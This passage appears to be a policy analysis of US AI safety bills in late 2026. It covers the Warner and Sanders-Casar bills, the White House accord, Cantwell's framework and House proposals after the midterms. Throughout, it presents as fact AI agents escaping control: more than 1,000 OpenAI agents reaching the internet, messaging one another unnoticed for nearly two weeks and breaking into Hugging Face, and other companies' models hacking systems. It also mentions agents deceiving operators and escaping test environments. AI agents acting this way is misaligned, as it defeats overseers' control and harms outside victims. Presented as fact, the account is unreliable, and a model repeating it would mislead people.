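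The definition may have become narrower by 23 September, when Sanders and Casar unveiled the legislation. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the first test as covering a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, which would exclude a model that only matched it. The sponsors may have changed the wording, or the reporter may have shortened it.

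Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not take the gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

The pause had two problems. Its length would depend on how quickly the executive branch created the new department, so a president could prolong it by stalling or end it early by rushing out weak rules. It would also begin before other countries had agreed to stop. The sponsors wanted the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, but Trump had claimed on 14 September that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. If he was right, a pause by American companies alone would give Chinese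 developers time to catch up.

Reports conflict on whether Sanders introduced the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) put the introduction on 3 September, but his office called the legislation "forthcoming" that day. The news site Forkast noted that it had no bill number, committee referral or list of cosponsors. On 23 September Sanders and Casar unveiled a bill to the Associated Press, but as of 6 December its formal introduction in either the Senate or the House was unconfirmed. Even if filed, it would have had very poor prospects in a Republican Congress that could not agree on much milder rules.

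### Warner's AI Safety Board

Warner, the Democratic vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote two AI safety bills in 2026. He introduced the first, S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, on 21 July. It would require developers to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency the models' weights at least 21 days before release. Companies that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day a model remained available, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*.

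He brought his second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, to the floor in September. Roll Call described its main provisions. An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set technical standards and security controls that the government could enforce. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

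The board's power to set binding standards would fill the main gap in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. If Halden planned to release its model on 1 May, it would have to give the board access by 17 March, 45 days earlier. The board could then check the model against a standard, such as one on help with biological weapons. Roll Call did not report whether the board could hold back a model that failed, or what would happen if the board had not finished its review in time. Those details would determine whether the board could delay or stop a release, or would only get advance notice of it.

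Even so, 45 days was 50% longer than the 30 days of government access under Trump's June order, and it would be compulsory. The House's FRONTIER Act had no comparable period of government access before every release. Warner was more lenient on incident reporting than the FRONTIER Act, which set a single 72-hour deadline. A 30-day limit might have permitted much of OpenAI's silence about the German website its agents had taken over.

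The July text posted by Sen. Warner's office (2026) defined a frontier model by its high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. This approach to coverage resembled the "capability-based" rules OpenAI requested.

| Bill | Federal body in charge | Main duty before release | Stage reached by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Energy Department testing program | Take part in testing and supply requested material | In the Commerce Committee since September 2025 |
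| Kennedy | None reported | Build in a kill switch, which the company controls | Blocked on the floor on 16 September |
| Sanders-Casar | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Get federal approval, once the pause has ended | Unveiled on 23 September, introduction unconfirmed |
| Warner's September bill | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Give the board access at least 45 days earlier | Blocked on the floor on 29 September |

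### The floor exchange of 29 September

Warner asked the Senate to pass his second bill on 29 September, the day Trump and AI executives signed the voluntary White House accord. The bill was so new that it had no number. If no senator had objected, it would have gone to the House, whose members had already left to campaign.

Warner told his colleagues that the bill was as "pared down as possible". He said he had not spoken to any senator of either party who thought Congress did not need to act. He argued for starting with safety because a failure there could leave Congress unable to deal with jobs, liability and national security later.

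Two other Democrats spoke in favor. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a cosponsor, argued that Congress could not rely on voluntary rules because companies heading toward "the biggest IPOs in human history" had a strong reason to prioritize their share price. Andy Kim of New Jersey mentioned the incidents that companies had recently disclosed and the steps some had taken in response. He thought the bill could be part of a broader approach to keeping AI under human control.

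Cruz objected, which ended the attempt. He said he shared the concerns about AI safety but was still working on his own bill with Thune and Klobuchar. That was a weak reason to wait, because Everett and Gold had reported the same morning that those talks had stalled.

His more substantial objection was that Warner's bill would give the safety board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". But his own draft reportedly also gave the department a part in examining models. The two men disagreed about whether the department should write the binding standards and how much of the final decision should belong to a court.

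They disagreed more deeply about state law. Cruz said federal standards "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws", so he evidently thought Warner's bill did not do enough to override them. Adding preemption might have satisfied him, but Warner would have lost support elsewhere. The coalition whose letter ARI had posted two weeks earlier wanted binding standards like Warner's but opposed any limit on stricter state laws.

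Cruz also presented AI as an economic and ideological race with China and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". His complaint about haste was fair, since senators had little chance to study a bill without a number, and a mistake in it could affect every frontier developer. But his own draft was still unpublished and he had canceled his committee's summer markup, which weakened his complaint about secrecy.

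Schatz told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election. Otherwise, he wanted Congress to deal with the issue in the lame-duck session. On 1 October Warner promised to keep pushing his AI safety bill, although he expected Congress to be away until after the election (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, did pass the Senate.

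### What one objection says about support

Cruz's objection is evidence that one senator opposed passing the bill that day, but it does not show how the other 99 would have voted. Once he had objected, supporters and opponents of the bill alike could stay silent. The 99 to 1 vote against the state-law ban in 2025 was far better evidence of senators' opinions because every senator who voted had to go on the record.

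Unanimous consent is also much harder to get than the 60 votes needed to end debate, and senators sometimes object to bills from their own party. Paul had blocked Kennedy, and on 30 September Cruz blocked a bill from Marsha Blackburn, another Republican. Her bill did not deal with frontier safety but would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) linked Cruz's objection to the pair's long dispute over AI regulation.

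Still, Cruz's objection mattered more than an ordinary senator's would have. As Commerce chair, he could also refuse to mark up Warner's bill, and because he was cooperating with Thune, the majority leader was unlikely to give up several days of floor time for a rival bill. Warner had no easy alternative while Republicans held the Senate, except perhaps to attach his bill to a must-pass one.

The bill probably did not have 60 votes anyway. Even if every Democrat had supported it, Warner would have needed more than a dozen Republicans. Hawley agreed with Warner that testing should be compulsory, but that did not commit Hawley to a Commerce Department board. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, told reporters the same day that Congress should start by bringing the industry together to work out rules for regulating itself, perhaps with some form of certification. Warner's claim that everyone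 he had spoken to wanted action may well have been true, but Tillis's comments show that senators disagreed about what kind.

Earlier reporting supports that judgment. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers divided even within their own parties, although Democrats generally wanted stricter rules than Republicans. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also described consensus as hard to reach and noted that Trump still opposed regulation.

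### Hawley's inquiry and the senators' briefing

Hawley also sits on the Homeland Security Committee, and he wrote to Sam Altman that its disaster management subcommittee planned to examine OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face break-in. He asked 16 questions about the incident and the company's response, and requested answers by 1 October, according to LaCasse. He called OpenAI's test "reckless", along with its reported failure to take precautions after discovering what had happened.

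The inquiry could produce facts that Congress would need to write a safety law, such as when OpenAI staff first noticed the problem and who decided what to do. Sanders's office said the company took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had reached the internet and were messaging one another. If so, a deadline for reporting incidents would have been of limited use on its own, because OpenAI could not report what it had not noticed. Congress would also need to require monitoring.

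But a letter, unlike a subpoena, cannot legally compel a company to answer. As of 6 December, neither OpenAI's replies nor any subcommittee findings appear to be public. Hawley's subcommittee was also separate from the Commerce Committee, so even damaging answers would have advanced his testing bill only if they changed Cruz's mind.

Sanders took a less confrontational approach and invited senators of both parties to a closed briefing at the Capitol on 16 September. LaCasse named three expected speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Toronto; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had taken part in an investigation of the Hugging Face hack.

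A closed briefing lets senators ask basic questions about a technical subject without an audience, but unlike a public hearing, it gives outsiders no transcript of what the experts said or how senators responded. Sanders and the speakers talked to journalists afterward, but the session produced no public finding or joint proposal that senators are known to have adopted. Sanders also attended a conference on AI that month alongside Republicans, including Steve Bannon, the former White House adviser. A week after the briefing, he unveiled his bill with Casar.

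## The White House accord, the October recess and the midterm elections

Hours after Cruz blocked Warner's bill on 29 September, President Trump published a voluntary agreement on AI safety that he had signed with executives from six companies. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch that day, according to Roll Call, but Amazon did not sign.

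The administration named the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the name refers to AI in general, not the systems Sanders wanted to ban. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the text fills one page, with a second for signatures.

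### Four layers of controls

Each company promised to set up four layers of controls and audits. The first is internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the wording, which covers "training and deployment" and "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The companies also promised to ensure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents since July.

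In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Public companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside firm and a board audit committee. But the law requires those audits, and the auditors apply common accounting standards. The accord sets no common standard for AI controls. Each company decides what its controls are meant to do, and the auditor assesses whether they do it. A company with undemanding controls could pass every time, as it could under the audits in Illinois.

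Suppose Halden, the invented company from the earlier examples, had signed. Its outside auditor finds that the software monitoring its AI agents misses one in five of their attempts to reach the internet. The auditor tells the board committee, which tells management to fix the software. Management replies that a proper repair would delay a product by three months and offers a partial one, which the committee accepts. Nobody has to disclose any of this outside the company. Under the FRONTIER Act, Halden would have to publish a redacted version of its compliance audit within 30 days, and a federally licensed assessor would report separately to the government.

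### The accord and OpenAI's request

Twenty days before Brockman signed, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules. In his post on the day of the request, Lehane wrote that AI's development called for steps beyond voluntary commitments, as Anadolu Ajansı's *OpenAI'dan ABD Kongresine, yapay zeka sistemleri için "zorunlu ulusal güvenlik düzenlemeleri" çağrısı* reported.

| Subject | White House accord | What OpenAI asked Congress to require |
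|---|---|---|
| Testing of models | Each company's own controls, during training and deployment | Evaluation by CAISI before public release, compulsory once CAISI is ready |
| Internal checking team | Yes | Not among the federal requests, though outside assessors would examine internal monitoring |
| Outside review | An auditor or evaluator that the company chooses, with no set frequency | A compliance audit every year, plus technical assessments by CAISI-certified organizations for the most capable developers |
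| Board committee | Yes | Not among the federal requests |
| Incident reports | None | Reports of critical safety incidents |
| Security of model weights | No specific promise | Protection of unreleased weights from theft |
| New standards | Companies meet regularly to write them | Common federal testing rules and shared measures of self-improvement |
| Penalties | None | Penalties for companies that break the rules |

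OpenAI's request and the accord come closest on outside review. OpenAI wanted the government to certify some of the reviewers and receive their findings, but under the accord a company chooses its own reviewer and keeps the findings. The signatories did not say how often reviews should happen or what would make a reviewer independent.

The accord's promise to prevent hacking covers models in training as well as deployed ones, while the incident reports in OpenAI's June Blueprint covered only deployed models. An episode like the Hugging Face break-in would therefore presumably breach the promise, but the accord would not require the company to tell the victim or the government.

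The week before, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Trump had agreed with China to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The channel would let American officials discuss an incident with China, even though no federal law on frontier AI required American developers to report one to the US government.

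### What happens if a company breaks its promise

The accord has no penalties, deadlines or regulator. Mascellino noted that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that never hired an auditor would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure, which can be serious for a company that depends on federal contracts or export licenses. But that pressure depends on the president's mood, and a company the White House favors might have little to fear.

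Two other laws could apply to some broken promises, though neither would let an official enforce the accord directly. California can penalize a large developer under SB 53 for failing to follow its own published safety framework, so a company that copied the accord's controls into that framework would make them enforceable in California. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose broken public promises deceive consumers, but it would have to prove the deception, and Trump appoints its members.

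Trump told reporters he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement, and suggested that a committee of about 10 people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also belong to it, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. These three officials are senior enough to get a chief executive's attention, but the accord gives them no right to inspect a model or read an auditor's report, so they would depend on what the companies chose to show them.

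### Trump's case for self-regulation

Trump argued for the accord largely by vouching for the people who had signed it. Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and compared the document to a constitution.

He also argued on economic grounds, promising at an event that morning never to "stifle the growth of a technology that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He described AI as a race with China in which there would be no second place. Vance likewise presented the administration as preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

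A better argument for the accord is that it could start immediately. Even a popular bill would have needed months to pass and longer to implement, whereas a board can appoint a committee at its next meeting. But the speed matters less than it seems, because the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised to. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord was meant to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety.

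On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". Both sides could cite this news, because OpenAI had shown real restraint and no law had required it.

But on the same day the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, noted that the story broke while Altman was presenting new products at the company's developer conference. The accord's second layer relies on an internal team to raise the alarm. If the Times account is right, people inside OpenAI did so and their superiors did not listen. The board committee might help if warnings reached it and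 its members were willing to overrule management.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and expected the consequences of such incidents to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that he blamed for unsafe decisions. Better auditing would not solve the problem of the race, because a company that delays a model to repair its controls loses ground to competitors, and the accord gives it no assurance that they would do the same.

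Money adds to that pressure. Schatz had argued on the Senate floor that companies planning large stock market listings would put their share price first. Altman's announcement that OpenAI would postpone its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" partly addresses that concern. But the company was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who would want a return too.

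### Whether the accord replaced legislation

House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared with Trump and the executives at the White House but did not commit to a bill. He told reporters that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and continue to deliberate "in the days ahead". When asked about legislation, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review.

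The accord's signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). They added that they would carry out the measures whether or not the government required them.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership, which Basu took as a claim that the job was done. Sacks was defending the administration's record. Amodei called the accord only "a start" and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". He had publicly called for slower AI development and could hardly present a page of voluntary promises as sufficient.

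In the short term, Sacks's reading better fits how House leaders acted. Johnson cited the accord as a reason the House did not need to rush, and Trump did not ask for a safety law. The order Trump signed that day called on Congress to legislate on AI only by writing the term "super intelligence" into federal law.

In the Senate, though, Cruz went on negotiating with Thune and Klobuchar.

In the accord, six rival companies had accepted in writing that an outside auditor should check their controls, which would make it harder for them to oppose a compulsory audit later. To turn the accord into a statute, Congress would still have to decide which companies the law covered, what the controls had to achieve, how often auditors should visit and who would read their reports. It would also have to decide what would happen to state laws, which the signatories did not address.

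### Cantwell's framework of 7 October

With both chambers away for most of October, members could publish proposals but not advance them. On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a six-point framework, without legislative text, that would give the federal government the central role the accord had left to companies. A Democratic committee aide said the framework could develop into more than one bill and that the aim was bipartisan legislation, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

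Under the framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, would set safety standards for frontier models. The standards would cover catastrophic risks, including loss of control and agents that escape secure testing environments. Models would face closer review if they had dangerous capabilities or could improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls. NIST would update the standards as the risks changed.

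The government and third parties would then test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the federal standards. This would fill the largest gap in the accord by giving auditors an outside standard to apply. If Halden's monitoring software missed one escape attempt in five, the auditor could compare that rate with a NIST requirement instead of with Halden's own intentions.

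The committee aide said that tests of whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, while a private tester might be able to check whether agents deceive their operators or escape. That division is sensible, and it gives the national laboratories, which Cantwell had favored in September, an obvious role without putting them in charge of all the testing.

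Cantwell wanted to require developers to publicly disclose potential risks and what they were doing about them. Developers would also have to report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. OpenAI had asked Congress only for ways to measure progress toward self-improvement. The reporting requirement would require NIST or Congress to decide where ordinary AI-assisted programming ends and unsafe self-improvement begins.

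The framework also differed from OpenAI's position on open models. Lehane had opposed using frontier rules to regulate open-weight models, but Cantwell wanted the NIST standards to address open-source models. Continuous testing would work less well for open models, because a developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Cantwell left the hardest political choice, enforcement, for later. The aide said it would emerge in discussions with partners and might include civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation. Roll Call's account mentions no power to stop a release. Without that power, a developer might accept a fine to get to market first.

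The plan was much stricter than Cantwell's earlier work. That year she had co-sponsored S. 3952, a bill by Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would write NIST's AI center into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. She had shown she could work with a Republican on federal testing, but voluntary standards are much easier for Republicans to accept than compulsory ones.

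She also went well beyond catastrophic risk. The framework covered children's use of AI, money for worker training, the use of AI in "consequential decisions" about people, and the American role in setting international standards. It proposed a partnership between government and industry on defensive AI, with federal help for states and cities to protect essential services from AI-powered cyberattacks. These additions could attract members who cared little about bioweapons, but they could also slow the safety rules down because each has its own opponents.

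Cantwell's framework could not get through the committee in October, so its importance depended on the election. Roll Call suggested it could set the tone for her possible return as chair if Democrats won the Senate.

### The House draft on suing developers

Also on 7 October, a House Democrat released a discussion draft of a bill that would make it easier for people harmed by emerging AI systems to sue the developers for damages, according to Law360. The House was in recess, so no committee could take up the draft before the election.

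Under the testing that Cantwell proposed, a regulator would try to find dangers before a model is released, while liability makes the company pay for harm afterward. That prospect gives a developer a reason to be careful even about risks that no regulator has thought of, and victims can sue without waiting for a federal agency to act. Liability could also cover ordinary injuries far below the House bills' threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. A family whose child came to harm after using a chatbot might benefit more from the right to sue than from an audit of bioweapon safeguards.

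Lawsuits are a poor defense against the largest disasters, though. Halden earned $8 billion over three years. If its model caused $100 billion in damage, the company would go bankrupt long before it compensated everyone. It therefore has less reason than society does to care whether an accident causes $20 billion in damage or $100 billion. Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem, but insurers might struggle to price a risk with no history.

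Liability had some unlikely supporters. OpenAI's Blueprint had accepted it for severe harms, without a blanket exemption, and Hawley was planning a liability bill in the Senate. They could still disagree sharply on details such as the standard of proof, since a company can support liability in principle while hoping for a standard that few plaintiffs could meet.

### Public opinion before the vote

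In a nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), which carried the Reuters report, gave neither the sample size nor the exact questions.

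The poll is evidence against the claim that people trusted companies to police themselves. Even allowing for a large error in the sample, a majority were worried. The finding on slowing development is less certain, because 55 percent is a small enough majority that different wording might have changed the result. The interviews took place before the accord, so they don't show whether it reassured anyone.

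The poll gave politicians a reason to appear concerned about AI, but neither figure measures support for a particular law. A respondent might worry about AI companies and still distrust Congress to regulate them. Someone who wanted slower development might have found OpenAI's request too weak, since it included no power to stop a release.

Data centers made AI a more immediate election issue. Communities across the country objected to the centers' electricity use, their effect on utility bills and other local costs. The opposition came from both parties, but it was more awkward for Republicans because Trump strongly supported construction. When reporters asked whether the issue could hurt his party in November, he said technology companies would make "massive contributions to communities". He said their executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to lower energy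 costs, and he predicted that data centers would become "very popular".

A candidate could therefore campaign against AI companies without taking a position on frontier safety. A voter angry about a data center might want lower electricity bills and have no opinion on who should audit AI models.

### AI money in the campaign

MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, received some of its largest individual donations of 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it a combined $25 million that year, according to federal election records cited by The Straits Times. They gave as individuals, long before OpenAI's September request, so the donation is weak evidence of what the company wanted from Congress. But Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, was also one of the president's major financial backers.

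Brockman also helped fund Leading the Future, a network of political committees launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The network supports candidates who favor a single national AI policy over separate state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group led by Brad Carson of ARI and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. That group backs candidates in both parties who want stronger safeguards, and it opposes preemption unless Congress provides those safeguards.

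The two groups agreed that Washington should make national policy but disagreed about how much protection it should offer in return for displacing state law. That was also one of the main disputes in the Senate talks. Campaign money may have made a compromise harder, because a member who moved toward either side risked attracting a well-funded opponent.

### The result on 3 November

Democrats won both the House and the Senate and will take control when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. The result improved the prospects for proposals like Cantwell's, because Democrats had generally favored stricter AI rules than Republicans and her party will decide which bills the committee considers.

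It is much harder to say that voters chose AI regulation. They were also voting on everything else that had happened under Trump, and many of those who cared about AI may have been thinking of data centers or jobs. The result also left the main obstacles to a safety law in place. Democrats would still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and Trump could still veto a bill.

### What stopped Congress before the election

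It was practically impossible for Congress to enact a law between 17 September and 3 November because the House was away. Nothing the Senate passed in that time could reach the president unless House leaders called their members back. If the House had kept its last two weeks of September votes, it would at least have been in session when Warner went to the Senate floor.

But the short calendar does not explain why so little was ready to pass. Cruz had canceled his committee's markup before the August recess, when there was more time. The FRONTIER Act had been in committee since July, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill for almost a year. The Senate was also in session in the second half of September, so Cruz's committee could have approved a bill then for the full chamber to consider after the election. Members acted quickly on urgent matters when they agreed, as they did in extending government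 funding.

Disagreement on substance better explains that failure. Gold and Wu found no consensus in Congress on 14 September, despite the warnings about AI risk. When Cruz confirmed on 29 September that his committee would not act before the election, he blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement, although blaming the calendar would have been less embarrassing. The negotiators had yet to settle how the government could block a model, and Cruz and the safety groups wanted opposite things on state law. They had no agreed text that two more weeks might have helped them finish.

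The White House's influence is harder to measure. The accord cannot have caused the September failures, because Trump signed it after the House had left and on the day Cruz confirmed that his committee would not act. Trump's earlier opposition could have mattered more. On 14 September he said existing powers were adequate, which gave Republicans a reason to avoid a difficult vote on a bill he might veto. Yet Thune defended the idea of guardrails to reporters that day, and Cruz was still negotiating two weeks later. In the House, though, Johnson adopted the president's position almost entirely.

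On this evidence, disagreement was the main reason Congress did not produce a bill, though the calendar also meant that a late agreement could not have become law before the midterms. Trump's opposition probably mattered most in the House, where it made Johnson's inaction easier to defend. Congress returned on 9 November, but the Commerce Committee appears not to have marked up Cruz's bill by 6 December. This also suggests that the calendar was not the main problem, though by then Democrats had reason to wait for their own majority.

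## New House proposals and the dispute over an AI committee after the election

On 19 November 2026, sixteen days after the midterms, House members released two plans for binding rules on frontier developers. Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined a new bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Both plans would let states pass stricter laws, which Trahan's July bill would have prevented in the areas it covered.

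Neither plan had full text that day. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats, meanwhile, were debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress. Some wanted a new committee for this.

### Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act

Trahan released a section-by-section summary of "her updated" bill and promised the full text later, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Jay Obernolte, who wrote the July version with her, appears not to have publicly supported the changes by 6 December. He had a reason to hesitate, because the revision gave up the single national framework he had argued for in June, but his silence does not prove that he opposed the changes.

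The biggest change was to preemption. The November version made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. If federal law gave Halden, the invented company from the earlier examples, 72 hours to report a stolen model, a state could still require a report within 24.

Keeping state laws in force would also deal with ARI's objection to the gap between the end of state enforcement and the start of the federal system. But developers would have to follow the federal rules and several sets of state rules at the same time.

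Trahan had already won support once by compromising on preemption. According to Capitol Releases, Public Knowledge, a nonprofit that works on technology policy, opposed the June draft because it would have barred states from adopting even light-touch rules on transparency and evaluation. The group endorsed the July bill after the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause.

Other revisions strengthened the outside reviews. According to Trahan's summary, evaluators would be guaranteed access, and the government would assign them. Under the July bill, a very large developer would have hired its own assessor from a list of federally licensed firms. A firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on its client, even if its payment does not depend on the result. Government assignment weakens that incentive because the developer can't choose a lenient reviewer. But the government would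 have to match each developer with a firm that understands its systems, and few such firms exist.

The more basic reason to guarantee access is that an evaluator that sees only what the company chooses to share can miss whatever is dangerous. If Halden let its assessor test a finished product but not the more capable model its own engineers were using, the assessor could write an accurate report and still overlook the larger risk.

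The July bill did not clearly require developers to adopt their assessors' recommendations. The revision would let the government order a developer to correct specific failures, and seek penalties or go to court if the developer refused. For example, if the assessor found that too many employees could copy Halden's model weights, the government could order the company to restrict access.

An order to fix one fault is also milder than suspending a model and easier to justify to a judge. A regulator whose only strong power is to shut down a product worth billions of dollars may hesitate to use it, and a company may count on that hesitation.

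The revision provided for an Office of AI Security, which partly answers the criticism that the July bill gave its new Under Secretary too little support. The office would still need a budget and people who know how to test frontier models, and AI companies can pay those people far more than the government can.

Trahan also lengthened the list of incidents that developers must report. The categories in the July summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026) did not clearly cover a safeguard that failed without causing harm, although near misses are often the best warning of an accident. A longer list gives regulators more of these warnings but also more reports to read, so the benefit depends partly on the new office having enough staff.

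### The SAFE AI Act

The other proposal called for a federal floor from the start, rather than after two rewrites. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" and argued that Americans' safety should not depend on a company's promise. The proposal would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work. The federal government would supervise them and could impose civil penalties for violations.

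The government would also have a "targeted" emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors promised due process, which should give a developer some way to contest a decision. The reach of this power would depend largely on how officials and courts read "immediate". If thousands of customers can already use Halden's model to get help with making a virus more dangerous, the danger is probably immediate. If Halden has only guarded the model's weights badly, the danger is serious, but a court might not call it immediate until someone tries to steal them, and the government would have to rely on ordinary penalties until then.

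Maloy's support gave the proposal a Republican sponsor. She said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use, and she wanted an outside check on that work. She also wanted to let Utah and other states set their own safeguards. Her position was less unusual for a Republican than the Senate talks might suggest, since conservatives often defend state authority on other subjects and Chip Roy of Texas had rejected federal preemption of AI laws in June.

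Beyer said the sponsors were still taking advice on the text from experts and the committees that would handle the bill. They published a discussion draft on 2 December, in a release that called it the "boldest, most comprehensive legislation to date", according to Targeted News Service. As a draft, it could not yet go to a committee vote. It is unconfirmed whether Trahan had published her promised text by 6 December.

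| Subject | Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors named in November | Trahan | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer |
| State laws | Federal floor | Federal floor |
| Federal supervisor | Office of AI Security | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Outside review | Evaluators with guaranteed access, assigned by the government | An outside check on companies' work |
| Incident reports | Longer list than in July | Required |
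| Enforcement | Orders to correct specific failures, backed by penalties and courts | Civil penalties |
| Dangerous models | Government power to block them | Emergency power when the danger is serious and immediate |
| Published on 19 November | Section-by-section summary | Outline |
| Full text by 6 December | Promised, publication unconfirmed | Discussion draft, 2 December |

The two plans have a lot in common, and their sponsors could probably merge them. The main practical differences in November were that Trahan had worked out evaluation and enforcement in more detail and that the SAFE AI sponsors still had a Republican among them.

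### Schiff's licensing bill

In the same week as the SAFE AI draft, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a stricter bill, the MONITOR Act. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two bills with the FRONTIER Act and finds that all three have a similar structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced AI and the government could block dangerous models. It considers the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive.

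A license changes who has to act first. Suppose Halden plans to release a model on 1 May and the regulator has not finished examining it by 30 April. Halden would have to wait under a licensing law, but under a law with only an emergency power it could release the model unless officials could show by then that it is dangerous. Licensing is therefore safer when the regulator is slow or uncertain, but it lets a slow or hostile regulator hold back a harmless product.

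Hashim and colleagues thought Schiff's bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. Critics had said the voluntary reviews were licensing in practice, and a statute could at least give companies published criteria and a right of appeal.

All three bills go well beyond OpenAI's request, which left the final decision on release with developers. OpenAI also wanted Congress to eventually preempt state frontier laws, but none of the bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

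### Why preemption lost ground

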